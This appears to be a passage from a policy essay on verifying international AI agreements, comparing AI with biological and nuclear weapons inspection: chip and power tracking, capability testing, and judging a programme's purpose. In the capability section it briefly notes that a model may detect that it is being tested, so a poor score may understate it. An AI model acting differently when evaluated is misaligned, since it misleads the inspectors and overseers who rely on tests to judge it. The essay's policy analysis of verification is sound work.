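The existence of a secret programme is easier to detect for AI than for biological weapons, at least while the most advanced AI systems need tens of thousands of scarce chips. The Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme among ordinary factories, and a modern one could be much smaller. A large AI programme could also be hidden in an ordinary building, but it would still need chips that few companies can make and electricity that someone has to supply. If a few hundred chips ever become enough, AI programmes will no longer be easier to detect.

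A biological programme's capabilities are easier to check than an AI programme's if it uses familiar germs. A laboratory can identify anthrax from a sample, and scientists already know roughly what anthrax does. Fujimoto and Benz explain that nuclear inspectors also had an objective physical standard, which let them tell two Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons. In their view, AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Testers can run a model thousands of times, which nobody could do with a weapon meant for people, but a poor score may mean only that they asked the wrong questions or that the model detected the test. They also have to be sure the state has given them the right model. A newly engineered germ is much more comparable to AI, since its effects on people may be just as uncertain.

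A programme's purpose is the hardest thing to check in both fields, and probably harder to check in AI than in biology. The quantity of a germ gives some clue to its intended use, but the size of a general-purpose model gives almost none, and its owner can use it for sabotage by changing its instructions. The best evidence would be complete records of how people use the model, but armies and companies would most want to keep those records private.

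Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is therefore convincing for a treaty that permits civilian AI but bans armies from using the same systems. It is much weaker for a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors could check that limit by counting chips and measuring power use. Verification would still depend on technology that is not ready and on finding chips that are already missing. But these are practical problems that governments could start on before agreeing on any limit, and every chip that leaves a factory untracked adds to the number they would later have to find.
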